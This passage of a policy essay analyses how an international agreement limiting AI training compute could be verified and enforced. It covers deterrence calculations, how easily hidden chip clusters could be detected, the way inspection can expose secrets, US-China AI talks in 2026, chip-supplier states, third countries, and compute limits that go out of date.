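With δ at 0.95 and m at 1, endless punishment deters cheating as long as the gain is no more than 19 times the loss per period. That limit falls to about 9.3 times the loss if the cheating runs for two periods, about 3.4 times for five, and about 1.5 times for ten. Delay weakens deterrence because the cheater collects more gains and the punishment is further away.

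Even this calculation assumes that other states can still punish a cheating state once they catch it. A state that secretly built a decisively powerful AI might be able to ignore sanctions or defeat an attack. L would be zero from that point on, so no threat of later punishment would deter it.

The other members would have to stop the project before it finished. If the state gains D by finishing and loses C if others stop it, and r is its chance of finishing, cheating doesn't pay when

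r × D ≤ (1 − r) × C

If D is 100 and C is 10, r can't be higher than one in eleven. The others would need to stop at least ten attempts out of eleven, which is much harder than punishing most cheats eventually.

How much a government expects to gain by racing depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Suppose it values winning the race at 100 and a catastrophe at -1,000. If it thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, it expects to gain 89 by racing. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, which according to Scher and colleagues is roughly the risk of human extinction many experts estimate, it expects to lose 10. It then has no reason to race unless it thinks its rival will do so anyway. Evidence that raises a government's estimate of the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as a larger penalty would. But a government that privately thinks the danger is small would still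 be tempted to race, and its rivals can't see what it thinks.

### How long a hidden run would take

The time available to stop a violation depends on how many chips the violator can hide. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. The times in the table are scaled from that figure, assuming that the chips run at half their maximum speed and that adding chips shortens the run proportionally. In practice, very large clusters wouldn't achieve a proportional speedup. The second column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on detection.

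| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | How easily outsiders could find them | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Very hard, as they fit in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Hard, as the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly visible to satellites unless someone conceals them | 28 hours | 3 years |
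| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal, though not impossible | 3 hours | 4 months |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks, well before its next register was due. One such training run would probably not be decisive, since dozens of existing models used more computing power. A 10^27 limit is easier to enforce, because a state with 10,000 hidden chips would need about three years to reach it, and in that time someone might reveal the project or a satellite might spot the building. But the higher limit would let everyone legally build much more powerful systems.

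Some chips are already hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million advanced AI chips, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that owned them. They think most of the rest could be traced too, leaving roughly a million untraced. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. Nobody makes a claim about a data centre they are hiding, so someone has to find it before any claim about it can be checked.

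The fastest violation may be an open one. By the same arithmetic, a country with a million chips in declared data centres could reach 10^27 operations in about 12 days. Inspectors would notice at once, but other governments would have less than two weeks to respond. To prepare for this, MIRI's draft would concentrate the chips in places where others could disable them and allow limits on how many new chips members make. It would also have inspectors confirm that chips stay switched off when their use can't be reliably checked.

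### Inspection that reveals too much

These measures may be hard for the United States and China to accept from each other. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman asked why rivals keep paying for arms races when an agreement would leave both with more money and the same balance of power. Their answer concerns inspection:

1. Each side will limit its arms only if it can check that the other isn't secretly building more.
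2. The inspections that provide this assurance also reveal what the other side has, where it keeps it and how well it could defend it.
3. A rival can use this information to plan an attack or gain an advantage in the next dispute.
4. If the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, they can't make an agreement, even though both would like one.

Suppose the United States would need to examine 60 percent of what Chinese data centres do, but China could safely show it only 40 percent. Goodwill could not close that gap, but a method that revealed fewer secrets might let China safely show 70 percent, which would make an agreement possible.

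Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Some treaties avoided it. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors under the INF Treaty could stand at the gates of designated missile plants and weigh, or sometimes x-ray, departing vehicles without entering the plants.

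AI makes the problem worse in one respect, because someone can steal a model by copying its files, which isn't possible with a missile. Under MIRI's draft, a country planning a medium-sized training run would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical staff, and hand over the finished model if asked. Inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices from the building, and the staff would log who had seen what. These precautions would reduce theft, but they may not satisfy a government that already suspects its rival of spying.

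The draft also deliberately makes inspection useful for an attack. Scher and colleagues want governments to gather chips in declared facilities partly because such facilities are easier to watch and disable, which should discourage cheating. A government that fears its rival will also see a register of those facilities as a list of targets. Chinese officials will know that Iran's declared nuclear plants were later bombed.

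Better technology could help. Security features built into a chip might confirm that it was not training a large model, and do so without revealing its other work. Limits on how fast chips exchange data could also help separate ordinary use from training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors can reliably control chips once these are in monitored facilities, but they assessed only technical feasibility. They left out commercial secrets and national sovereignty, the obstacles Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

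### What the United States and China have agreed so far

In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

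None of this commits either government to register chips, admit inspectors or limit training. Enforcement scholars would expect two rivals to do this much without penalties, because it requires so little of them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe that it can catch up.

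The incident channel could still be a useful first test of the managerial view. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Managerial scholars think states can solve such problems of definition and capacity together. If one government reported an embarrassing incident that the other had not discovered, that would be some evidence that reporting can work without a threat, while reports of incidents already in the news would provide very little.

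Exchanging test methods may matter more in the long run. If both governments saw the same dangerous behaviour in their own models, their estimates of the risk might move closer, and each would have less reason to think the other secretly wanted to race. The exchange could also have the opposite effect if the tests mainly showed both governments how useful the models were for hacking.

### Chip-supplying states

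Chip production is much easier to watch than chips already in use, because few companies are involved. Besides ASML, the main ones are TSMC in Taiwan, which makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three makers of the special memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips from the factory to work even if the agreement covered quite small clusters. Production records would also provide a check on other countries' declarations.

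The suppliers would give up sales and some independence. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, even one between two members. The Dutch government, which has been reluctant to follow the United States alone, would give both countries a veto over ASML's exports.

A joint agreement, however, would remove one reason for that reluctance. Dutch and Japanese companies lose Chinese customers when they follow American controls, and China has every reason to resent it. If China had accepted the same limits, it couldn't easily punish suppliers for applying them, and the two powers together could put far more pressure on a supplier than either could alone. Coe and Vaynman think this kind of collusion upheld the NPT. The powers could also offer the side deals Verdier described, such as payment for lost sales. Any such deal would have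 to cover all the suppliers, since each will hesitate if a competitor can take its customers.

Taiwan is a special case because China claims it and would not want to treat it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that although Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, it already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest something similar for chips. But the IAEA arrangement doesn't give China a leading role, whereas inspectors in TSMC's factories would answer to a body that China helped to run. Taiwan would be showing its most valuable technology to the government most likely to attack it. It might still agree if the United States promised to protect it and it believed that promise.

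China also supplies chips, and its industry is growing. Nobody outside China can cut off the chips that Chinese factories make, so tracking them would depend on the same reciprocal inspection as the rest of the bargain between the two powers.

### Third countries and the leaders' own firms

Most third countries couldn't build a decisive AI, so the agreement requires less of them. They would have to find and register their clusters, let inspectors in and stop smugglers. Many would need help, because a government can't register a 17-chip cluster it doesn't know about, and 120 days is very little time to search a whole country. They would need trained staff and the chip makers' sales records. If a small country submits its register late, the first response should be an offer of help.

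The agreement would also reward members, since only they could own large clusters or buy chips freely. That reward would shrink if China sold its own chips to outsiders, just as Russia's reactor sales meant that states lost little by refusing the Additional Protocol. Countries outside MIRI's agreement could still rent computing power from data centres in member countries. This is fairly safe because inspectors would monitor those data centres, but it gives outsiders less reason to join.

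Third countries would also judge whether the rules are fair. MIRI's draft is more equal than the NPT in one respect, since its limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. It is less equal in how members make decisions. Those two countries are the only initial members of the council that runs the agreement, and inspectors from either could refuse to approve a medium-sized training run in France or Brazil. The leading countries would also keep the powerful models they had already trained, much as the five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons. This advantage would be smaller than in the nuclear case because anyone can download some of those models, but the most capable ones are usually private.

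Third countries will probably also look at how the leaders treat their own companies. In the United States the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed in September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

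The accord doesn't limit the size of training runs. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

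The United States imposes binding chip rules on a company in Malaysia but accepts voluntary promises from a company in California about what it trains on those chips. The chip rules also bind American exporters and serve national security more generally, but this doesn't help persuade Malaysia that large training runs are so dangerous that everyone must accept limits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. A foreign official could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to slow down other countries.

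The nuclear record suggests that this impression alone wouldn't stop many governments from cooperating. Countries that complained about the NPT mostly decided whether to accept new duties based on their other interests. But most of them had never wanted a bomb, whereas nearly every government wants AI for its economy. A strict compute agreement would therefore require third countries to give up more, and resentment could affect what they did more often.

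The United States would need binding rules for its own companies in any case, because a treaty that limits training would do little if companies could ignore it. Scher and colleagues point to the American laws that applied the chemical weapons and ozone treaties to private industry. The accord could be a step toward such rules, since its signatories accepted that its measures might later become law. If Congress did limit training at home and third countries then seized more smuggled chips without any new threat or payment, that would be better evidence for the legitimacy view than the nuclear record has provided.

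### Matching mechanisms to duties

The table gives the mechanism that seems most likely to secure compliance with each duty. These are judgements drawn from the nuclear and export control records, since nobody has tried these mechanisms in a compute agreement.

| Duty | Rival AI powers | Chip-supplying states | Third countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report clusters | Reciprocity, with satellites and sales records as a check | Common reporting rules for a few large companies | Staff, training and sales records |
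| Admit inspectors | Reciprocity, if inspection can protect secrets | Protection of trade secrets, and security promises for Taiwan | Access to chips as a reward for joining |
| Limit training runs | The ability to stop a run early, and a shared belief in the danger | Shared limits, with compensation if factories must cut production | Possible loss of chip supplies, and limits that bind the leaders too |
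| Control resale | Self-interest in keeping chips from others | Joint pressure and side deals that cover every supplier | Help first, then rewards and penalties; perceived fairness may affect effort |

The limit on training by the rival powers is the weakest entry and the most important. No outside authority could force either power to comply. The council in MIRI's draft acts only by consensus, so neither government could use it to punish the other. Each would have to verify and enforce the agreement by its own means, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their arms treaties. Reciprocity gives each a reason to keep complying, but a state that expects a decisive gain from leaving won't be deterred by the prospect of its rival leaving a few months later.

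### Limits that go out of date

The managerial view is especially relevant to the limits themselves, because changed circumstances could make them useless even if every member complied. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that initially took 10^24 operations to train would take 10^22 after a little over four years, which a developer could do on 16 H100s in about a week without telling anyone.

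Progress can also come in jumps. The same draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. After such a jump, a fixed limit would be as little use as the old whaling quotas, even if members fully obeyed it.

Managerial scholars would give an expert body the power to adjust the limit, just as the IMF's board could interpret the Fund's rules. MIRI's draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately for 30 days if waiting would be dangerous. After that, the change lapses unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it. A government whose companies had found a better method would lose the most from a lower limit, so it would have the most reason to use its veto. Downs would recognise this problem, because a dispute about updating a number can be a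 dispute about who gives something up.

The treaty could avoid this by setting out the reductions from the start. The limit could fall by two-thirds each year unless the council voted to keep it higher. A veto would then block a relaxation of the rules instead of an update. But progress might be faster or slower than the schedule, and each reduction would affect more universities and companies that had never come near the old limit.

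MIRI's other answer is to slow the progress by restricting research. Its draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre, and many researchers would see the restriction as an attack on legitimate science. Inspectors would depend on researchers' cooperation for information.

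Falling computing needs also make cheating harder to detect. If a dangerous run takes 10,000 chips today, it would take about 1,100 in two years, which is too few for satellites to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten call this an "enforcement breaking point". Secure chips may take two to five years to develop, and governments would then have to install them or retrofit old ones. An agreement that started with weak inspection and waited for better technology could therefore lose its ability to find hidden clusters before the new chips were ready.
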